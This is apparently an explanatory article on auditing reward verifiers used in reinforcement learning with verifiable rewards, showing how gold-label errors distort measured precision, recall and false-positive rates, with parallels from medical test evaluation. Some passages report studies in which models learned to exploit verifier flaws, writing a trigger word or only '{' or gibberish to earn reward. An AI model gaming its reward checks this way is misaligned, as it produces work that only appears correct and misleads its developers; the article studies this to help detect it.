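# Correcting verifier precision and recall estimates for errors in the gold labels

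## Verifiers, audit sets and gold labels

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program, called the verifier, that automatically decides whether each output earns a reward. Verifiers make mistakes, so developers audit them by collecting a set of outputs, obtaining a label for each that they treat as the truth (the gold label), and counting how often the verifier disagrees with it. Gold labels contain mistakes too, and developers who ignore them can badly misjudge the verifier. Most of the available corrections come from medical statistics, where researchers often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes.

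The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training open language models. Earlier methods used a second, learned model to score outputs. The recipe replaced it with a function that pays a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. In a typical training step the model samples several outputs for one prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) computes for each output

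advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A group in which every output gets the same reward teaches the model nothing.

### Three kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts verifiers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a standard case. For maths problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a set of rules could check it. The rules must recognise equivalent mathematical forms, since a checker that only matches strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

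A test suite runs the output instead of reading it. In SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks drawn from GitHub, the model sees the code and a bug report, and its patch earns the reward only if it passes hidden tests that the original developers wrote when they fixed the bug. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that such collections admit a task after checking only that the reference fix passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. These checks show that a model can earn the reward, but they don't show that the tests accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one.

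Where neither rules nor tests are enough, a language model can act as the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge gives a yes or no on every criterion, and the reward combines these verdicts by weight. Because each verdict is binary, an auditor can treat it like any other acceptance or rejection. The study scored its candidate judges against the majority vote of a panel of other models, so the gold labels were model verdicts as well.

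According to Gupta and Joshi, answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct outputs, while model judges mostly err by accepting incorrect ones. Exceptions include a reward model in their survey that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### The audit table

An audit needs a sample of outputs, each with a verdict and a gold label. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled such a set for mathematical verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training collections, generated two responses per problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each of the 8,000 responses by whether it agreed with the reference answer.

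Crossing verdicts with labels produces four counts. Take an invented audit of 10,000 outputs, 6,000 of them correct, and suppose for the moment that the gold labels are never wrong:

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 5,700 | 40 | 5,740 |
| Verifier rejects | 300 | 3,960 | 4,260 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts (5,700 / 6,000 = 95%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts (40 / 4,000 = 1%). *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct (5,700 / 5,740 ≈ 99.3%). *Youden's J* is recall minus the false-positive rate (0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94). A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry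 no information about correctness.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the table, whereas precision uses both and so depends on how many of the outputs are correct. If the same verifier is run on harder prompts, where only 500 of 10,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 475 correct outputs and 95 incorrect ones, and its precision drops to 83%.

Published audits often fill in only one row, which makes the result easy to misread. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-judge 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models called 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. That is a share of the rejected outputs, not the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. In the invented audit, the corresponding share is 300 / 4,260, about 7%, while the verifier rejects 5% of correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues audited the other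 row, the accepted outputs, and found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong by a conservative rule. Precision on those patches is therefore at most about 74%, but the false-positive rate could be almost anything, because this part of the audit did not cover patches that failed.

All of these definitions refer to *true correctness*, which is whether an output really meets the stated criterion. An audit never measures this directly. When the gold labels contain errors, the same calculations give *apparent* rates, which may differ noticeably from the true ones.

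### Why a false-positive rate near 1% can matter

One wrong acceptance in a hundred is often harmless, but much depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given the output's true correctness, it is independent of the prompt and the output. A systematic error depends on them, for instance on a keyword in the output or on its format. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, for example by producing the keyword, but not random ones.

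Suppose a prompt is too hard for the model and all eight sampled outputs are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If it accepts exactly one, that output gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the training step pushes the model towards that wrong output. If the verifier's errors are random, the next false positive will push the model in a different direction. But if the verifier accepted the output because of a recognisable feature, the model starts to produce that feature more often and the verifier accepts more wrong outputs, so the 1% measured in the audit no longer describes its false-positive rate on the model's current outputs.

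Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained small models on decimal sums, where the right answer is always known, with a verifier that also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something resembling code followed by an arbitrary number, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero. Another version of the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When they halved the accepted range by keeping only answers on one side of the right one, the initial false-positive rate fell but the training outcome got worse.

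The same thing happens without any planted flaw. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model as a judge, which improved both its precision and recall in their static audit. After about 450 steps of training with this judge, the model being trained had learned to get responses accepted by writing only "{" or gibberish.

Gupta and Joshi cite a counterexample, an experiment in which leaky programming tests inflated the training reward, but false positives did not increase over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer. They read the literature as showing that the harm depends less on an error's rate than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They add that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a model's outputs keep changing as it trains. So it matters a good deal to an auditor what the 40 wrongly accepted outputs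 have in common, and the auditor can identify those outputs only by using the gold labels.

### How gold labels go wrong

Two rates describe the quality of gold labels, and different faults raise each of them. The *gold false-reject rate* is the share of truly correct outputs labeled incorrect, and the *gold false-accept rate* is the share of truly incorrect outputs labeled correct.

Annotators, whether people or models, can mark a correct response as incorrect or an incorrect one as correct. Xu and colleagues manually checked 200 of the responses that both of their models had labeled correct and found one whose solution was missing a component.

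An incomplete answer key mostly produces false rejections. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected supposedly wrong answers to maths problems and found that a fair number were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key recorded only one. In other cases the key was fine, but the comparison software did not match the same answer written in a different format. Keys can also be unusable from the start. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes an audit that removed 4,471 of 38,272 maths problems, 987 of them because the problem or its reference answer lacked essential information.

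Tests can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of over-strict tests from a benchmark in which three experts had screened every problem. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In the other, the tests cover three separate bugs but the description mentions only one. Tests can also be too weak. Zhang and colleagues show a patch for the data-analysis library pandas that passed every test while ignoring an argument it was supposed to respect.

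The last source of error is an ambiguous criterion. For example, a patch may produce an error message worded differently from the original developers' message. Zhang and colleagues consider a test for the exact wording reasonable as protection against later changes to the code, but wrong as a label for a task that never specified the wording. Gupta and Joshi note a similar problem in mathematics, where a right answer reached through faulty steps is correct if the criterion is the final answer but incorrect if the criterion is sound reasoning. Even experienced reviewers sometimes disagree about what is wrong with a task. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named low-coverage tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. Statistical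 correction is little help here because it assumes that each output is either correct or incorrect, so the auditor has to settle the criterion first.

Some of these faults are hard to detect from the audit alone. Huang and colleagues had two people check 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and agreement was very close (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). But the people, like GPT-4o, judged each response against the reference answer supplied with the problem, so a wrong reference answer would mislead the people, GPT-4o and the verifier.

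### The medical counterpart

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 209 articles, sets out the settled vocabulary that diagnostic research uses for this situation. The test under evaluation is the *index test*, and the benchmark for it is the *reference standard*. Only a reference standard with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity counts as a *gold standard*. (Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so the verifier in the invented audit has a specificity of 99%.) In these terms, a verifier is an index test and most gold labels, despite the name, are imperfect reference standards. Treating an imperfect reference as perfect causes *reference standard bias*. The comparison is limited because a model trained against a verifier can learn to trigger its false positives, which patients do not do with a diagnostic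 test.

The review divides the available methods into four groups, according to what the evaluator has to work with:

| Group | What the evaluator has | Methods found | Equivalent in a verifier audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gold standard | A perfect test, applied to only some of the patients | 51 | Fully reliable review of part of the outputs |
| Correction methods | An imperfect reference with known sensitivity and specificity | 7 | Gold labels with known error rates |
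| Multiple imperfect references | Several fallible tests of the same patients | 4 | Several annotators, models or test suites labelling the same outputs |
| Other methods | Agreement studies, rates of positive results, or a different study design | No count given | Agreement between two sets of labels |

Most work has gone into the first group of methods, which verifier auditors can use only if they have some labels they trust completely. Of its 51 methods, 48 adjust for patients who did not get the gold standard test. The other three are for studies that gave those patients a weaker reference test instead.

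The seven correction methods use the reference's known error rates to calculate the index test's sensitivity and specificity algebraically. One of them gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value.

With several imperfect references, an evaluator can combine them by a fixed rule, ask a panel of experts for a decision, or fit a latent class model, which treats each patient's true state as unobserved and infers it from the pattern of results. A fourth method, discrepancy analysis, retests only the patients on whom the index test and the reference disagree. It is cheap and intuitive, but the reviewers report that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. They also regard agreement studies as exploratory, to be used alongside other methods. Huang and colleagues' kappa of 0.93 is an agreement result of this kind. It is reassuring about the labels but does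 not give their two error rates, which a correction would need.

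## True and apparent error rates

So far the gold labels in the invented audit have been perfect. Suppose instead that they are wrong on 2% of the correct outputs and 2% of the incorrect ones, and that the verifier's errors and the label errors are *conditionally independent* given whether an output is correct. For example, the labels are wrong on 2% of the correct outputs that the verifier accepts and 2% of the correct outputs that it rejects. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, but real verifiers and labels often violate it, and then the bias can change direction.

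### The table an auditor sees

A wrong gold label moves an output from one column of the audit table to the other. It cannot move the output to a different row, because the verifier's verdict stays the same. Of the 5,700 correct outputs that the verifier accepts, 98% (5,586) keep the label "correct" and 2% (114) get the label "incorrect". Of the 40 incorrect outputs that it accepts, 39.2 keep the label "incorrect" and 0.8 get the label "correct". The fractions are expected counts, averages over many audits of this kind. The rejected outputs split the same way:

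| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 5,586 + 0.8 = 5,586.8 | 114 + 39.2 = 153.2 | 5,740 |
| Verifier rejects | 294 + 79.2 = 373.2 | 6 + 3,880.8 = 3,886.8 | 4,260 |
| Total | 5,960 | 4,040 | 10,000 |

In each sum the first number counts truly correct outputs and the second truly incorrect ones. The auditor sees only the totals, and gets these rates by treating the labels as the truth:

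| | True | Apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 5,586.8 / 5,960 = 93.7% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 153.2 / 4,040 = 3.8% |
| Precision | 99.3% | 5,586.8 / 5,740 = 97.3% |
| Youden's J | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Apparent recall and precision differ from their true values by a percentage point or two, but the apparent false-positive rate is almost four times the true rate. Of the 153.2 apparent false positives, 114 are correct outputs with wrong labels, so about three quarters of the false positives that the auditor would attribute to the verifier are label errors.

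The same labels would give a very good estimate of how often the model is right, 59.6% against a true 60%, because the 120 correct outputs marked incorrect and the 80 incorrect outputs marked correct nearly cancel. Deneef (1987), in *Evaluating Rapid Tests for Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, similarly found that many doctors consider throat cultures done in their own offices accurate enough for diagnosing strep throat, but that a culture used as the standard for evaluating a new rapid test has to meet stricter conditions.

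### Apparent rates as mixtures

Write R for the verifier's true recall, F for its false-positive rate and J for R − F. Let π be the share of outputs that are truly correct, a the gold false-reject rate and b the gold false-accept rate. The gold labels then mark as correct a share

g = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b

of all outputs, which is 0.596 in the example. Each column of the audit table contains some outputs that belong in the other. Let u be the share of "correct" labels that sit on incorrect outputs, and w the share of "incorrect" labels that sit on correct outputs:

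u = (1 − π)b / g = 80 / 5,960 = 1.3%

w = πa / (1 − g) = 120 / 4,040 = 3.0%

Under conditional independence the verifier accepts the misplaced outputs at the rate for their true class. Each apparent rate is therefore a weighted average of the two true rates:

apparent recall = (1 − u)R + uF = R − uJ

apparent false-positive rate = (1 − w)F + wR = F + wJ

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the same expressions for the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test. As long as J is positive, apparent recall is too low and the apparent false-positive rate is too high. Only gold false accepts distort apparent recall, and only gold false rejects distort the apparent false-positive rate. An incomplete answer key mostly causes false rejects, so it barely changes apparent recall.

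Subtracting one formula from the other gives

apparent J = (1 − u − w)J

and the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. It cannot exceed 1, because u and w are shares and so cannot be negative. To see that it is positive, substitute the definitions of u and w and simplify:

1 − u − w = π(1 − a)/g − πa/(1 − g) = π(1 − a − g) / [g(1 − g)] = π(1 − π)(1 − a − b) / [g(1 − g)]

The term 1 − a − b is the gold labels' Youden's J. The whole factor is positive if this term is positive, meaning that the labels carry some information, and the outputs include both correct and incorrect answers. The factor equals 1 only when a and b are both zero. So independent gold errors always pull an informative verifier's J towards zero without changing its sign. In the running audit the factor is 0.957.

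This factor does not depend on the verifier. If several verifiers run on the same audit set and each errs independently of the labels, their apparent J values rank them correctly. Apparent false-positive rates may rank them incorrectly because their formula includes recall. In this audit, a less accurate verifier with a recall of 70% and a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would have an apparent rate of 3.5%, lower than the 3.8% of the verifier in the running example, whose true rate is 1%.

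Precision follows a different formula, because it conditions on the verdict and not on the label. If P is true precision,

apparent precision = (1 − a)P + b(1 − P)

Apparent precision is too low when P is above b / (a + b) and too high when P is below it. With equal gold error rates the threshold is 50%, so an audit understates the precision of any reasonably precise verifier, but by no more than the error rate a. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example below the threshold, with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity, and reference labels that are wrong on 10% of each class. True precision is 80 / 260, or 31%, and apparent precision is 90 / 260, or 35%. The paper's conclusion lists precision among the metrics that independent errors lower, but in this example they raise it.

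### The share of correct outputs

Textbooks often recommend recall and specificity because neither depends on how common the condition is. As Foody points out, this holds only for a perfect reference. Both u and w contain π, so the apparent rates change with the share of correct outputs even if the verifier and the labelers behave exactly as before. For the running verifier and the same 2% gold error rates:

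| Share of outputs truly correct | Apparent recall (true: 95%) | Apparent false-positive rate (true: 1%) | True precision | Apparent precision | Apparent J (true: 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.7% | 1.1% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 87.9% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 0.86 |
| 60% | 93.7% | 3.8% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 94.9% | 27.3% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.68 |

When only 500 of the 10,000 outputs are correct, the gold labels mark 490 of them correct, along with 190 of the 9,500 incorrect ones. The auditor therefore computes recall from 680 outputs, more than a quarter of which are mislabeled. When 95% of outputs are correct, more than a quarter of the outputs used to compute the false-positive rate are mislabeled. The label errors never change precision by more than two points.

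Distortions of this size are familiar in medicine. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, quote a hypothetical case from the pathologist Paul Valenstein in which a test's true sensitivity is 98% but its apparent sensitivity is 67.1%.

The dependence on π matters particularly for a verifier in reinforcement learning, because training is supposed to raise the share of correct outputs. If a developer audits the verifier when the model gets 20% of problems right and again when it gets 60% right, the apparent false-positive rate rises from 1.5% to 3.8%, even though the verifier's true error rates have not changed. A model that had started to exploit the verifier would produce a similar rise. Two verifiers audited on prompt sets of different difficulty are hard to compare for the same reason.

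### Shared errors

Without conditional independence, a verifier can look better than it is. The verifier in the running audit makes 340 errors (300 wrong rejections and 40 wrong acceptances), and the gold labels make 200. They disagree when exactly one is wrong. When both are wrong about the same output, they agree, and the auditor counts the verifier as correct. With S shared errors, the number of disagreements is 340 + 200 − 2S.

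Under independence S would be 6.8, which is 2% of the verifier's 340 errors. It could be as high as 160, if the verifier wrongly rejected all 120 correct outputs that the labels miss and the labels wrongly passed all 40 incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts. The row and column totals stay fixed throughout, so S alone determines the whole table:

| Shared errors | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate | Apparent precision | Apparent J |
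|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 (independent) | 93.7% | 3.8% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
| 80 | 95.0% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0.93 |
| 120 | 95.6% | 1.0% | 99.3% | 0.95 |
| 160 (maximum) | 96.3% | 0% | 100% | 0.96 |
| *True rates* | *95%* | *1%* | *99.3%* | *0.94* |

When the verifier and the labels share as many errors as possible, a verifier that accepts 40 incorrect outputs has an apparent false-positive rate of zero. With 50 shared errors, seven times the number expected by chance, recall, precision, J and the false-positive rate all still make the verifier look worse than it is. Recall begins to make it look better than it is at about 82 shared errors, J at about 104, and precision and the false-positive rate at about 120, which is 60% of all the wrong labels. An auditor who suspects some overlap therefore can't tell from that alone whether the apparent rates make the verifier look better or worse than it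 is.

Subtil and colleagues express the same adjustment through covariances. If c₁ is the covariance between verdict and label among correct outputs and c₀ is the covariance among incorrect ones, dependence adds (πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀) / g to apparent recall and subtracts (πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀) / (1 − g) from the apparent false-positive rate.

A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how large this term can get. A fifth of the patients have typhoid, the new test has a sensitivity of 80%, and the reference detects half of the cases but never gives a false positive. If the two tests' errors are independent, apparent sensitivity equals the true 80%, because the reference has no false positives. A correlation of 0.4 between the two tests among the sick corresponds to a covariance of 0.08, which adds 0.2 × 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.16 and raises apparent sensitivity to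 96%.

A grader no better than chance can appear accurate if the reference labels share its errors. Foody simulated a classifier with 50% recall and 50% specificity, and reference labels that were wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. If half of the cases are positive, the apparent recall is 80%, the apparent false-positive rate is 20% and the apparent J is 0.6, although the true J is zero.

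*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) examines the BinaxNOW rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorization, the test missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR, the laboratory test used as the reference. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović estimates that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections. If the two tests' errors were independent, a reference with no false positives would leave apparent recall unbiased. The gap probably arises because both tests miss the infection when a swab picks up no virus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) initially asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. The apparent sensitivity of 84.6% meets that requirement, but the corrected range of 76.1% to 80% meets it only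 at its upper end.

Medical researchers worked out these results over a few decades. Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, examined measures of agreement and how they depend on prevalence. In a companion paper the same year, Gart and Buck showed that a new test's true rates can be recovered if the reference test's error rates are known and the two tests are conditionally independent. Obradović credits Deneef with showing that independent errors make a test look worse than it is, while positively correlated errors may make it look better. In 1988, Boyko, Alderman and Baron published a case study of how the bias varies with prevalence under independence. They advised against comparing two tests when there was strong reason to suspect dependence, until better methods existed.

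Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of the statistical methods, warned that correlation between errors is more likely to be positive in practice, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, concluded that highly correlated errors inflate apparent sensitivity and specificity and that slight correlation can bias them either way. Obradović objects that this conclusion rested on numerical examples and never defined "highly correlated". Hawkins and colleagues later gave a general account by tracking how each kind of reference error moves patients between the cells of the table, and they cautioned against any sweeping statement about the direction of the bias.

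### Agreement and accuracy

An apparent rate measures how well a verifier agrees with the gold labels, but the auditor usually wants to know how well it distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. Apparent recall, for example, is the share of outputs labeled correct that the verifier accepts. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out that if an evaluator treats human labels as the truth, a language-model judge's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate describe its agreement with the annotator.

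Sometimes an auditor wants to measure agreement with the labels themselves. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, accepts expert readings of an X-ray as an adequate reference when developers claim only that their model finds what experts see on that X-ray. It objects when developers describe the same agreement as detecting the disease. Likewise, a developer can take a verifier's apparent rates at face value if the verifier is meant to imitate a particular group of annotators, but not if it is meant to recognise correct proofs.

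Medical regulation leaves some room for confusing apparent rates with true ones. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) allows a reference standard to be imperfect as long as the field agrees it is the best available method. According to Obradović, manufacturers may report results against such a standard as sensitivity and specificity, even though these are apparent rates.

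Agreement with the labels is most misleading as a measure of accuracy when the verifier is more accurate than the labels. An ordinary audit assumes that the labels have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. It therefore counts every disagreement against the verifier and can never show that the verifier is more accurate than the labels. In the running audit, a perfect verifier would appear to have a recall of 98.7%, a false-positive rate of 3.0% and a J of 0.957. The flawed verifier with 160 shared errors has an apparent J of 0.963 and no apparent false positives, so it would score better than the perfect verifier on both measures.

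The verifier in the running example accepts 1% of incorrect outputs, while the gold labels mark 2% of them as correct. Yet the verifier's false-positive rate in the audit is 3.8%.

An auditor who knows the labels' error rates and can defend conditional independence can invert the formulas to recover the true rates. An example from Obradović shows why knowing the error rates isn't enough. A reference with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agrees with a new test on 90% of patients, and the disagreements split evenly between the two kinds. A perfect new test would produce exactly these counts, and every disagreement would be an error in the reference. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would produce the same counts if it made all of the reference's errors and an equal number of its own.

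## Why small gold-label error rates hide rare false positives

In the running audit, gold labels that are wrong only 2% of the time turn a false-positive rate of 1% into an apparent 3.8%. The formula for the apparent rate explains the difference. With w again standing for the share of "incorrect" labels that sit on correct outputs,

apparent false-positive rate = w × recall + (1 − w) × true false-positive rate

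Here w is 2.97%. The verifier accepts 114 correct outputs that are labeled "incorrect", and these add 2.8 percentage points to its apparent false positive rate. The verifier's real mistakes add about one point.

### The floor

A verifier with 95% recall that never accepted an incorrect output would still have an apparent false-positive rate of 2.8% in this audit. As long as the verifier and the labels err independently, the apparent rate cannot fall below w × recall, so with the same labels a verifier could get below 2.8% only by rejecting more correct outputs.

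The floor also hides improvements to the verifier. Suppose a developer fixes 90% of the verifier's false positives, so the true rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The apparent rate falls from 3.8% to 2.9%, and the developer would conclude that the fix had removed less than a quarter of them. The absolute drop of 0.9 percentage points is still nearly correct because recall did not change.

A bigger audit doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the apparent rate of 3.8%, when the true rate is 1%. For a sample of 100 outputs, a typical 95% interval for the apparent rate runs from about 0.9% to 15%, which includes the true rate. For 1,000 outputs it runs from 2.3% to 6.1%, for 10,000 from 3.2% to 4.4%, and for 100,000 from 3.6% to 4.0%. These intervals also assume that the outputs are independent, which fails when several of them answer the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite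 a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight outputs for one prompt. If apparent false positives clustered as strongly, 10,000 outputs from 1,250 prompts would give only about as much information as 2,100 independent ones, so the interval would be wider but still centred on 3.8%.

The height of the floor depends mainly on the gold false-reject rate and on the share of outputs that are correct. For a verifier with 95% recall and no false positives, and gold labels that wrongly pass 2% of incorrect outputs, the apparent false-positive rate is:

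| Gold false-reject rate | 20% of outputs correct | 60% correct | 80% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.39% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.72% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 15.4% |
| 2% | 0.48% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 26.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 16.1% | 46.8% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 12.6% | 27.5% | 62.7% |

The gold false-accept rate hardly matters. Raising it from 2% to 10% moves the running floor only from 2.8% to 3.1%.

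When the floor is small, it is roughly the gold false-reject rate times recall times π / (1 − π), where π is the share of outputs that are correct. The last factor, the number of correct outputs per incorrect one, is 0.25 when the model gets 20% of its outputs right, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. As the policy (the model in training) improves, the gold labels wrongly reject more correct outputs, and there are fewer incorrect outputs to dilute those errors. Going from 20% to 80% correct raises the floor about fifteenfold.

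An auditor can measure the false-positive rate on prompts that the model rarely solves, where the floor set by label errors is low. But the verifier may behave differently on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier working without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the responses got stronger. A verifier's true false-positive rate can therefore also rise during training, so an auditor who sees an increase of a few points can't assume that it is all label error.

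### When one class is very rare

Content moderation routinely faces an extreme form of this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a daily random sample, weighted towards popular and risky items, and Pinterest corrects the estimate for the weighting.

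Suppose that one view in 1,000 goes to violating content and that the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless views. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violations, and the labeler flags 999 of the other 999,000. Even if it catches every real violation, about half of its detections are false and the measured prevalence is about double the true one. If it catches only 90% of violations, the estimate is still 90% too high. Missed violations can't distort the estimate as much, since a recall of 90% lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts to minimise false positives and treats recall as a constraint.

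The same arithmetic applies to a verifier audit, with the classes swapped. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and the gold labels reject 0.1% of its correct outputs, about half of the outputs labeled incorrect are actually correct. A perfect verifier would accept that half, so its apparent false-positive rate would be about 50%.

Dobi and colleagues leave their estimate uncorrected until the labeler's false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. Under that rule, the running audit would need no correction, because its labels wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs and mark 40.4% of all outputs as incorrect, a ratio of about one to twenty. But the rule is meant for estimating how common incorrect outputs are, and estimating how many of them the verifier accepts takes far more accurate labels. Lowering the floor to 0.1%, a tenth of the verifier's true false-positive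 rate, would require labels that wrongly reject no more than about one in 1,450 correct outputs.

### A worse verifier can come out ahead

The floor is proportional to recall, so it is lower for a verifier that rejects many correct outputs. Suppose a second verifier has a recall of 50% and a true false-positive rate of 2%. It accepts 3,000 correct outputs and 80 incorrect ones. The gold labels mark 60 of the correct outputs and 78.4 of the incorrect ones as incorrect, so its apparent false-positive rate is 138.4 / 4,040, or 3.4%. The running verifier has a higher apparent rate, 3.8%, even though it accepts half as many incorrect outputs and nearly twice as many correct ones.

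How far apart two verifiers can be and still swap places follows from the formula. Call their recalls R₁ and R₂ and their true false-positive rates F₁ and F₂, with the first verifier better on both. The second has the lower apparent rate whenever

F₂ − F₁ < [w / (1 − w)] × (R₁ − R₂)

In the running audit, w / (1 − w) is 120 / 3,920, or 3.1%, so a 45-point gap in recall can hide 1.4 points of false positives. Any verifier with 50% recall and a true false-positive rate between 1% and 2.4% would look safer than the one in the audit. If 80% of the outputs were correct, the upper end of that range would be 4.7%.

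This matters when developers select verifiers automatically. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to improve a verifier for models that operate websites. The agent had to maximise agreement with human labels, and the system rolled back any change that raised the measured false-positive rate. With gold labels like those in the running audit, this rule would reject a change that raised recall from 50% to 95% and kept the true false-positive rate at 1%, because the apparent rate would rise from 2.5% to 3.8%.

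Ranking by Youden's J avoids the reversal as long as both verifiers are scored against the same gold labels and their errors are independent of the errors in those labels. The running verifier has an apparent J of 0.90, and the second verifier has 0.46. The order can change if one of them tends to repeat the errors in the labels.

J is also a reasonable metric for reinforcement learning, at least when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi explain that false positives give every output some extra expected reward, which the algorithm removes when it subtracts the group mean. The remaining difference in expected reward between a correct and an incorrect output equals J. But J weights recall and the false-positive rate equally, so a verifier with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has the same J as the one in the running example. In a code-generation experiment that they cite, two training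 runs used verifiers with the same J of 0.3. The run with mostly false negatives ended at 16.0 and the one with mostly false positives at 14.6, compared with 20.8 without noise. J also doesn't reflect whether a model can learn to trigger some of the false positives, so a developer worried about exploitation still needs the false-positive rate itself.

### How often gold labels are wrong

The most useful number for an auditor is w, which can be estimated directly by re-checking a random sample of the outputs labeled incorrect. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did nearly this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, using a stratified sample of 150 attempts at web and desktop tasks that five benchmarks' own checkers had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed all those on which the models disagreed plus 30 on which they agreed.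 Sixteen of the 150 (10.7%, with a 95% interval of 6.7% to 16.6%) were successes that the checker had missed. Another 4.7% of the attempts came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a machine without a battery reading.

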